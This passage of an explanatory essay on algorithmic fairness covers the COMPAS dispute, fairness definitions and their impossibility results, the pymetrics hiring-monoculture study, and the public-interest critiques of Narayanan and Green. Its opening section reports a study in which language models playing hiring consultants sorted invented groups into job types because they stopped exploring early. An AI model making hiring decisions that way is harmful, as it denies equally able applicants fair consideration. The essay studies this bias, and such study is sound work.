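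Developers filter their data and adjust their models after training, so these calculations can't predict how quickly a real stereotype would grow. New tendencies can also spread in the same way as old prejudices. For example, some recent models favour applicants with typically Black names, and a successor trained on their hiring decisions could learn that preference.

### Four invented groups

In July 2026 the press reported that language models had developed new stereotypes. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested 15 models. The original paper is *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). An early version of it lists 16 models.

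Each model played a hiring consultant in an imaginary town whose people belonged to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Its task was to make as many successful hires as possible. In each of 40 rounds it was given one vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant and was immediately told whether the hire had succeeded. The vacancies came from 20 jobs of four types, with doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor as examples of the four types. The model was not told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

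Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the models sorted the groups into different types of job:

stratification = 2 − average of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. H is 2 for a group spread evenly across the four types and 0 for a group confined to one type. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting).

| Who chose | Stratification |
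|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because 40 hires rarely spread perfectly evenly. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones, even though they did better on BBQ, a standard test for social stereotypes. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

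The sorting arose because the models stopped experimenting too soon. If a model hires a Tufa doctor who succeeds, that success favors choosing a Tufa for the next such job. With a 90% success rate, the first failure comes on the tenth hire, on average, and each type of job came up only about ten times in the game. The model may therefore never try an Aima doctor. Like the lender, it sees outcomes only for the people it selects, so it can't learn that an Aima would have done equally well.

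The earlier rounds stayed in the conversation and served as the models' data, although the models were not retrained during the game. The models' choices had created representation bias in that data, even though every recorded outcome was true and no past injustice had put the Tufa ahead.

In most cases, which group got which jobs changed considerably from one run to the next. If the models had associated the names with certain jobs from the start, the same group should have got the same jobs every time. The pattern was much more consistent when Wu and colleagues used real racial groups and jobs associated with them in American stereotypes.

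The researchers also asked models to fill single vacancies with no earlier rounds to learn from. Over 400 choices, the stratification index stayed below 0.25, the benchmark for random assignment. That benchmark is too high, because random assignment would give only about 0.02 over that many choices. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when answering directly, so it may have started with some preferences. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.04, and in the full game it still sorted the groups more than people did.

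Since all applicants were equally able, the sorting didn't lower the models' scores. In another version, each group was best at a different type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%, so experimenting would have raised the models' scores. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

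The game gave the models only a group name, whereas a recruiter has a CV. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the sorting by an average of 0.70 on the index. The models are also old, though the trend among them gives no reason to expect newer ones to do better.

Telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. Offering a bonus for variety, which shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same type of job, worked much better. Most models then sorted the groups into jobs less than random assignment would, though Gemini still favoured some groups for some jobs. When groups really do suit different jobs, the bonus leads to fewer successful hires. An employer that has tried only one group in each job can't know whether the bonus would have this effect.

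## What the mathematical definitions of fairness can and cannot detect

An employer or regulator who suspects a system is biased usually starts by comparing its results for different groups. Computer scientists have turned such comparisons into fairness definitions, mathematical conditions on a model's outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mentions a survey of eleven of them. Some of these definitions cannot hold at the same time, and a badly biased system can satisfy others.

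### What the definitions require

Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants high-risk or low-risk. Two years later, the court checks which defendants the police have arrested again and counts them as reoffenders. The table shows the results for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffended, labelled low-risk | 200 | 80 |
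| Did not reoffend, labelled high-risk | 200 | 80 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low-risk | 300 | 720 |

In the formulas below, G is a person's group. D is 1 if the tool labels the person high-risk and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the records show that the person reoffended. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of people in group A whom the tool labels high-risk.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk:

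P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The tool fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates across groups, because it labels 50% of group A and 20% of group B high-risk. A tool that predicted perfectly would also fail, since 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffended. A careless employer can pass by interviewing the best 10% of its male applicants and a random 10% of its female applicants, but it will overlook most of the strongest women.

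Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require the tool to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first line compares false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled high-risk. The rate is 40% in group A (200 out of 500) and 10% in group B (80 out of 800), so the tool fails this test. The second line compares false negative rates, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low-risk, which is 40% in both groups.

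Predictive parity requires the high-risk label to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Of the people the tool labelled high-risk, 300 of 500 in group A and 120 of 200 in group B reoffended. Both rates are 60%, so the tool passes a fairness test that requires them to be equal.

Calibration applies the same idea to every value s of a score S, without any cut-off:

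P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

A stricter version also requires the score to match the actual rate of reoffending, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% reoffend. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once a court adds a cut-off. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores either 60% or 90%. If half of these people in one group score 90%, then 75% of them will reoffend. If only a tenth of those in the other group score 90%, then 63% of them will reoffend.

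Similar treatment of similar people, or individual fairness, compares individuals instead of groups. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, write it as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then d′(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here d measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, d′ measures how much their decisions differ, and ε and ε′ are small numbers. The definition requires that people who are nearly alike get nearly the same decision. Friedler and colleagues prove that a system that gives only yes-or-no decisions can't fully satisfy this requirement, because two nearly identical people on either side of the cut-off get opposite decisions. They adapted the definition from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which avoids the problem by comparing people's chances of each outcome. An applicant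 just below the cut-off might have a 49% chance of an interview, and one just above it 51%. Choosing d is harder, because somebody has to decide, for example, how many years of experience make up for a missing degree.

Counterfactual fairness asks whether the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group:

P(D(G←A) = 1 | x, A) = P(D(G←B) = 1 | x, A)

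The person has features x and belongs to group A, and G←B means changing the person's group to B, along with everything that group membership has caused. Researchers who swap only the names on CVs test something narrower. In the lender example, the second group of applicants had fewer savings because sellers and banks had kept their families from buying homes. An applicant from that group might well have had more savings if she had belonged to the first group, so a model that relies on savings fails the test. Applying the test requires a theory of what group membership causes, and no record can show how the applicant's life would have gone otherwise.

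### Why a tool cannot satisfy them all

The court tool passed predictive parity but had unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this follows from the groups' different base rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups.

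The formula follows from counting people. If a share p of a group reoffends, the tool correctly labels a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group high-risk. For each correct high-risk label it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.6 means two wrong labels for every three correct ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly labelled high-risk by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

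With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, the results are

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

Better programming cannot make these two numbers equal while the PPV, the FNR and the base rates stay as they are. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never mistakenly labels anyone high-risk. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

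A court can choose which definition to give up. To lower group A's false positive rate to 10% and keep the PPV at 60%, the tool would have to miss 85% of the group's reoffenders, 425 out of 500. Alternatively, the tool could have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. The high-risk label would then be right for 75% of the people who got it in group A but only 43% of those in group B, and a judge who interpreted it the same way for both groups would be too harsh on group B. Chouldechova thinks that unequal PPVs may be the best choice in at least some cases, because the alternatives help one set of defendants by making error rates for another more unequal.

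### The dispute over COMPAS

These definitions became famous through COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

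| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the data | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, nearly twice the share of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the ratings meant about the same for both groups, and ProPublica's own data supported this. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

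Both sides were right about the numbers. Putting the base rates, false negative rates and PPVs from the table into Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding. The base rates are less reliable because, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This also affected the PPVs, which Northpointe's defence relied on, but it hardly changed the error rates.

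Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in risk ratings between Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

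How much the gap in false positive rates between groups matters depends on how courts and agencies use the scores. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to every sentence, the groups' average sentences for people who won't reoffend differ by that amount times the gap. If the rating adds 12 months and the gap is 0.22, as in ProPublica's figures, the difference is about 2.6 months. But some American agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a false positive may then benefit the person who receives it.

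Philosophers disagree about which measure reflects fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different groups. Others focus on errors because they show whether everyone is judged with equal care. The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle the matter, because "like cases" could mean people with the same score or people who will behave in the same way.

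Neither measure is a reliable sign of fairness by itself. Suppose the police in the first example arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, the tool labels them all low-risk, and none of them reoffends. Group A's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20% (200 out of 1,000), although the tool treats nobody better than before. An unfair tool can also be calibrated. If the tool considered only group, and gave everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20%, each score would match its group's reoffending rate exactly, but a first-time offender in group A would score higher than a career criminal in group B.

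Both sides also used new arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova warns that this could distort any test of fairness, because American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures she cites. If the police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, the base rates in the table are wrong, and so are the error rates and PPVs. Even perfect figures would not settle whether courts should jail people for crimes they might commit.

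### Which biases each definition can detect

| Bias | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates | Calibration and predictive parity | Similar treatment | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Show a gap but not its cause | Can approve it | Can approve it | Can approve it | Can detect it, if the causal theory is right |
| Representation | Can miss it | Reveal it if the test has enough people from each group | Reveal it if the test has enough people from each group | Can miss it, because it does not test accuracy | Can miss it, because it does not test accuracy |
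| Population | Mislead if the test has the wrong mix | Mislead if the test has the wrong mix | Mislead if the test has the wrong mix | Covers only the people tested | The causal theory may not hold elsewhere |
| Measurement | Show a gap but not its cause | Miss it if the test uses the same labels | Miss it if the test uses the same labels | Misses it if d relies on the distorted records | Can detect it, if the causal theory includes it |

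The lending example shows how historical bias can go undetected. The lender satisfies predictive parity, because 95% of approved applicants in each group repay, and it treats everyone with the same savings alike. Its error rates differ, since it rejects 25% of the reliable applicants in the first group and 54% in the second. But a real lender could not calculate these rates, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

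A model with no errors passes every fairness test based on error rates. The firm that never promoted part-time mothers had such a model. Comparing selection rates would reveal the disparity, because the model recommended none of these women for training. But the comparison can't show whether the cause is an unjust promotion policy, bad records or a real difference in ability, and the remedy depends on the cause.

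Measurement bias is harder to detect, because error rates and calibration treat the recorded label as the truth. The model trained on the police records of two unequally patrolled districts was perfectly calibrated to those records, although it was wrong about offending. (The same problem hid the bias in the care-management software, which used cost as its label for need.)

Error rates are well suited to finding representation bias, but measuring them reliably takes even larger test sets than measuring a group's overall accuracy. If the test set for a hiring model includes 100 women, 20 of whom would do the job well, the false negative rate for women is calculated from those 20 alone.

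Population bias can change some measures without changing others. When the village clinic bought the hospital's heart model, the false positive rate stayed at 10% and the false negative rate at 20%, but the PPV fell from 77% to 20% because far fewer of the clinic's patients had heart disease. An audit at the hospital would have given the clinic the right error rates but led it to dangerously overestimate the chance that a patient with a positive result had heart disease. Error rates can change too, for instance if the clinic's patients have milder disease that is harder to detect.

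Selection rates need no labels, so an organisation can calculate them from its real decisions as soon as it has made enough. A court that wants error rates has to wait two years to see who reoffends.

### What each definition assumes about the records

Friedler and colleagues argue that people who disagree about fairness definitions often disagree about how records relate to reality. They distinguish the qualities an organisation would like to base a decision on, such as a student's ability, from the records it has, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about them.

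One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that records closely reflect people's real qualities. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the relevant qualities, so a gap between them in the records comes from how people were measured.

Suppose a university admits students who score at least 60 on a test, and the average score is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. One applicant from group A scores 62, and one from group B scores 55. If the test is accurate, the university should admit only the applicant from group A, and adding 10 points to group B's scores would put the weaker applicant ahead. But if the groups are equally able and the test understates everyone in group B by 10 points, the applicant from group B should have scored 65 and is the stronger of the two. In that case, treating equal scores alike would discriminate against group B.

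Friedler and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly guarantees fairness between individuals. If the groups are really alike, giving them similar results guarantees that the process doesn't discriminate. Each method can fail if the other assumption holds instead.

The university could partly test these assumptions by checking whether students from group B do better in their courses than students from group A with the same test scores, though the course grades might have the same fault as the test. It might find that the test explains 4 of the 10 points and worse schools the other 6, in which case neither assumption is right. According to *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), the true rate usually can't be measured in cases such as reoffending, so people have to reason from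 assumptions.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but the decision should ignore the difference because it comes from things outside people's control. No test result can refute that reading, because it is a moral view about what the university owes students from bad schools.

Their framework links individual fairness to trust in the records and group fairness to the belief that groups are alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) objects that this link is not necessary. A university could compare individuals but treat a score of 55 from a bad school as similar to a 65 from a good one. It could also compare groups by calibration, which accepts the gap between groups in the records. The objection is sound, and it strengthens their main point, because the choice between comparing individuals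 and comparing groups matters less than whether to believe the records.

### Four million applications to one hiring vendor

American regulators use a version of equal selection rates called the four-fifths rule. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 35/50 = 0.7, which is below four fifths and may prompt an investigation.

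The gap must also be too large to put down to chance. The usual test is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If an employer selects 5 out of 10 people from one group and 3 out of 10 from another, z is only 0.9. With 500 and 300 out of 1,000, it is 9.1.

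Friedler and colleagues point out that the four-fifths rule assumes the groups are alike. The result also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. An employer that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another passes, because the ratio of selection rates is 0.92, but it rejects people from the second group at five times the rate of the first.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) applied the rule to real decisions by pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The data covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees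 from random people in its own database. The models recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or more, and employers probably rejected most of the others without further consideration.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, they found no violation. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio was 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion.

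But the results were different when positions were tested separately. After correcting for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions broke the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives these as shares of applicants, but the paper counts applications.) If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people.

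Pooling can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The model recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance job. Each group's total is 110 out of 200, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.6.

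The true number of affected positions may be higher, since only 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers had to leave out positions where too few did. The researchers also could not tell whether the models chose good employees, or whether a fairer model would have worked equally well.

The gaps appeared even though the games asked nothing about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know the cause. Training the models on current employees could have introduced any of the four data biases. Those employees might reflect past discrimination, include few Black people, differ from the people who apply, or be a poor guide to who does the job well. Comparing selection rates doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

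### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, about 3% of these applicants would be rejected every time (0.418⁴). A more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce, for every number of applications.

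The paper's abstract reports that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once. The result for four positions is more reliable because it covers nearly 36,000 people.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several firms. Some employers also shared the same model. But even careful recruiters working independently would repeatedly reject a person who was badly suited to all the jobs, and the researchers had no measure of how suitable people were.

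To get around this, they looked at an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that might lead employers to reject the same people.

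The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people can't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to a more realistic set of positions, applicants needed to apply to 25 to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

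*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will get none, whether or not the employers use the same software. This is right when the number of jobs is fixed, but it also matters who the 10 are. A shared model may reject the same 10 people every year instead of spreading the harm among different people.

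None of the group definitions of fairness would detect that every employer is rejecting the same people. Suppose ten employers each consider the same 100 applicants from each of two groups and reject 40 from each group. The two groups' selection rates are equal at every employer, whether the employers reject different people or all reject the same 40 from each group.

### Diagnostics or legal limits

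Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, restates a view from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook written with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. The three consider equal error rates a meaningful measure, but think all such measures are at best diagnostics that can warn of possible discrimination by a decision-making system. They say nobody should treat these measures as constraints to satisfy.

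If an employer tossed a coin for each applicant, its selection rates and error rates would be 50% in every group, but it would learn nothing about who could do the job. Narayanan fears that some real hiring tools are not much better than a coin toss. Journalists who tested Retorio, a program that assesses people from video, found that it gave much higher scores when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same recording. According to Narayanan, vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but have not let independent auditors check whether the products can predict job performance.

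Treating a measure as a target also encourages people to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. A court could equalise false positive rates by missing 85% of one group's reoffenders, and a vendor could pass the four-fifths rule by pooling its clients' results.

The argument for enforceable thresholds is that an employer can ignore a diagnosis that doesn't oblige it to act. The four-fifths rule lets a regulator open an investigation without seeing the model's code, knowing the cause of the gap or proving that anyone meant to discriminate. No agency could study 1,746 positions in depth, but it can calculate the ratio for each and start with the worst. In practice, the rule already works as a diagnostic with legal consequences, since an employer that fails it is not automatically guilty under American law and can still argue that its method serves a legitimate business need.

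A 2025 executive order put this kind of discrimination claim under scrutiny, so its future in the United States is uncertain. Badly written rules can also fail. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which would have hidden the gaps at pymetrics. Employers also have discretion over whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors test each position separately.

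A threshold is compatible with the view of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan if an employer that crosses it must explain the gap or change its process, and if staying within it doesn't count as proof of fairness. Vendors would lose a selling point under such a rule, because they could no longer offer a passed audit in place of evidence that a product works.

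## Judging a system by injustice: the public-interest standard

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to look for fraud among 10,000 people on benefits, 200 of whom are cheating. The model flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest claimants, and these rates are the same across ethnic groups, sexes and ages. It therefore flags 160 people correctly and 980 wrongly. The 980 lose a few minutes if a flag means that a caseworker phones to ask for a missing payslip, but some of them will fall behind on the rent if it stops their payments until they prove their innocence.

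The model has equal error rates in both cases, so a fairness audit would give the same result for both. The cases differ under the public-interest standard, where the test is whether the system's decisions are unjust to the people affected.

### What the standard asks

An investigator can start with a system's purpose, but a good purpose does not justify every means. Between 2014 and 2019 the Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined many sources of data about citizens to find likely welfare and tax fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Looking for fraud is legitimate because it protects money meant for people in need, and neither the campaigners who took the government to court nor the judges disputed that the state may do it. In February 2020 the court in The Hague nevertheless stopped SyRI for violating the right to private life. The system had not proved useful at finding fraud,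 and the government had kept its workings secret.

SyRI's poor results matter because a prediction that doesn't work cannot justify the burden it puts on people. In the invented welfare office, 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are correct. That is seven times better than choosing claimants at random, but an official who treats a flag as proof will be wrong six times out of seven.

Judging whether a system is unjust also requires asking who bears its errors. Narayanan observes that employers use automated video interviews and games mostly to screen people for low-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build such tools. The errors therefore fall mainly on people with low incomes. A fairness definition that compares groups within one hiring system can't detect this disparity, because it leaves out people the system doesn't screen.

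Whether people can contest a decision may matter as much as how accurate the model is. If all 980 honest claimants appeal and officials correct 90% of the mistakes, 98 people are left with a wrong decision. To get the same result without appeals, the office would have to cut the model's false positive rate from 10% to 1%. Real appeals help less than this, because some people never appeal and others lose their homes while they wait. The office should therefore also keep paying people until it has heard them.

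*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need ways to challenge decisions collectively, in addition to voting and public discussion. One claimant may get her payments back without learning that the same fault affected hundreds of others.

Having a say before a system is built is different from being able to appeal its decisions later. The philosopher John Dewey described a public as the people whom an action seriously affects, even indirectly. For the welfare office, this public includes claimants' children and landlords as well as taxpayers. Consultation can take place after the contract has been signed, so it counts for little unless the people consulted can change the design or stop the project. They may also question whether the system should exist. For example, if most of the suspected fraud consists of mistakes on a confusing form, making the form clearer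 would do more good than using a model.

No agreed test combines these questions. The philosopher Virginia Held concluded in 1970 that talk of the public interest presupposes a political system for deciding between rival claims, so no formula can settle in advance what that interest is. AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* finds three overlapping senses of "public interest AI": giving public institutions their own AI systems, using AI for good causes, and making existing systems less biased. Züger (2024), in *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker*, reports that the two professors worry the phrase could become a marketing label.

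Lists of what matters also differ in scope. Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, lists bias as one of eight problems. The other seven include weak accountability, invasive data collection, the concentration of AI in a few companies, and the exploitation of workers who maintain AI systems. A product could pass every bias test and still have most of these problems.

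The public-interest standard has no formula, so it is easier to abuse than a threshold such as the four-fifths rule. An agency can simply claim that its system serves the public. Answering the standard's separate questions is harder, because an outsider can check most of the answers. For example, an auditor can find out how many flags were right, how long an appeal takes, and whether the agency changed anything after consulting claimants.

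### Where the fairness definitions fit

A system can satisfy a fairness definition and still be unjust, because it can treat every group equally badly. The office that stops payments when someone is flagged has equal error rates across groups, yet it may ruin hundreds of honest people. It could satisfy the definition even with a false positive rate of 50%, as long as the rate was the same for every group.

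Failing a definition is not always unjust either. Suppose 40% of the households in one district and 10% in another can't afford to heat their homes, and a council's program finds exactly these households and sends them a grant. Its selection rates are 40% and 10%, so it fails demographic parity. To pass, the council would have to refuse people who are cold or pay people who are warm. The difference has a good reason, which is that the grant is for people who need heating. (The council might still ask why one district is so much poorer, but refusing grants there would hardly help.)

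The definitions are therefore most useful as evidence about who bears the errors, which is one of the standard's questions. A large gap between groups needs an explanation, and whether the gap is unjust depends on that explanation.

### Narayanan's case against the fairness frame

Narayanan thinks computer scientists have given this evidence far too much weight. In Narayanan's view, asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system of officials, rules, software and appeals. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in the COMPAS risk scores, one could still object that courts should not jail people to prevent crimes they may never commit, that defendants can't understand or challenge the scores, or that the scores help delay reform of a bad system.

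On this view, a statistical gap is often a symptom of a broken institution. Many employers don't know how to pick good staff, and impressive software lets them avoid admitting it. Narayanan calls equalising the software's results across groups "a bandage for a bandage", because it leaves the hiring process as arbitrary as before.

Narayanan also finds that companies and governments are more willing to fix a disparity than to provide explanations and appeals. Adjusting a model is a technical job, but appeals need staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to automate. Vendors have repeatedly promised full automation when selling their tools and then, when errors appeared, pointed to small print requiring a person to make the final decision.

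Other disputes are political, and no definition of fairness can settle them. In 2016 Amazon chose the neighbourhoods for its free same-day delivery by cost and efficiency. Journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely to live in these neighbourhoods as white residents were. A mathematician can write a fairness definition to match any view of how much extra a delivery company should spend to make up for a history of segregation, but Narayanan thinks that amount should be decided by democratic debate.

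Judging a whole system can lead researchers to ask whether detention is justified at all, a question that an audit comparing Black and white defendants would not address. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them. A survey of hypothetical choices is a rough way to value liberty, but its findings bear on every defendant.

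Other researchers ask whether prediction is worth its cost. Suppose a council has £1 million for grants of £1,000. It could spend £200,000 on a predictive model and help 800 households, 720 of them (90%) in real need. Or it could use a crude rule that is right 75% of the time and help 1,000 households, 750 of them in real need. The crude rule is less accurate but reaches 30 more households in need, and the council would miss this option if it only compared models on accuracy and fairness.

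The best reply to Narayanan is that victims often cannot see a wrong until somebody measures a disparity. A rejected applicant can't tell from the letter that a program has marked down women. The pattern appears only across thousands of decisions, and it is easier to measure in a centralised system than in the scattered judgements of human officials. Narayanan accepts much of this. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements after complaints of discrimination, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with this kind of accountability, and says that none of it would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action.

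Disparities also give courts something to act on. A judge can't easily order an employer to have a sensible hiring process, but can ask why it rejects one group twice as often as another. So the claim that fairness research prevents deeper reform needs evidence, and Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test. Narayanan is more persuasive about what the research leaves out, since measuring gaps between groups would not have given the 980 honest claimants an appeal.

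### Green's substantive fairness

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, also objects that the definitions isolate a decision from its context, and offers a method for taking that context into account. Green borrows the distinction between formal and substantive equality from legal philosophy. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same criteria at the moment of decision. Substantive equality means considering social hierarchies, in which some groups hold others in an inferior position, and whether a decision worsens those hierarchies.

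Suppose a court had a perfect tool that identified every defendant who would reoffend and nobody else. The tool would have equal error rates across groups and would be calibrated. If the court jailed everyone it identified, it might jail half the defendants from group A and a fifth of those from group B. If discrimination and poverty had raised group A's reoffending rate, Green argues, the court would be punishing people for conditions that society had imposed on them, and the tool's accuracy would make this look fair.

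The first step in Green's method is to ask whether the gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision deepens it. If neither is true, the ordinary fairness definitions are appropriate. If either is true, the next step is to look for reforms before and after the decision, and only then to ask whether an algorithm could help with them.

A government can weaken the link between race and risk before the decision. Green cites evidence that better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime. Weakening the link would also ease the conflict between definitions of fairness. In the earlier court example, the false positive rate was 40% in group A and 10% in group B. If reforms cut group A's reoffending rate from 50% to 30%, its false positive rate would fall to 17% by Chouldechova's formula.

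After the decision, a court can weaken the link between risk and punishment. Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for minor offences and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Courts can also respond to high risk with practical support, so that someone wrongly labelled high-risk gets unneeded help instead of jail. Algorithms have a smaller role in these plans. They help clear old criminal records in some American states, and they might also direct support to the people most likely to need it.

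Green's method does less than the paper's title suggests. Green accepts that no tool can satisfy all the definitions of fairness as long as the groups' rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Green proposes making the conflict smaller and less harmful, which is worthwhile but slow. A judge who must decide tomorrow whether to release someone can't wait for better schools, and still needs to know whether the risk score is wrong more often for some groups. Green's method therefore adds to the older tests but cannot replace them.

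### Structural injustice and reasonable disagreement

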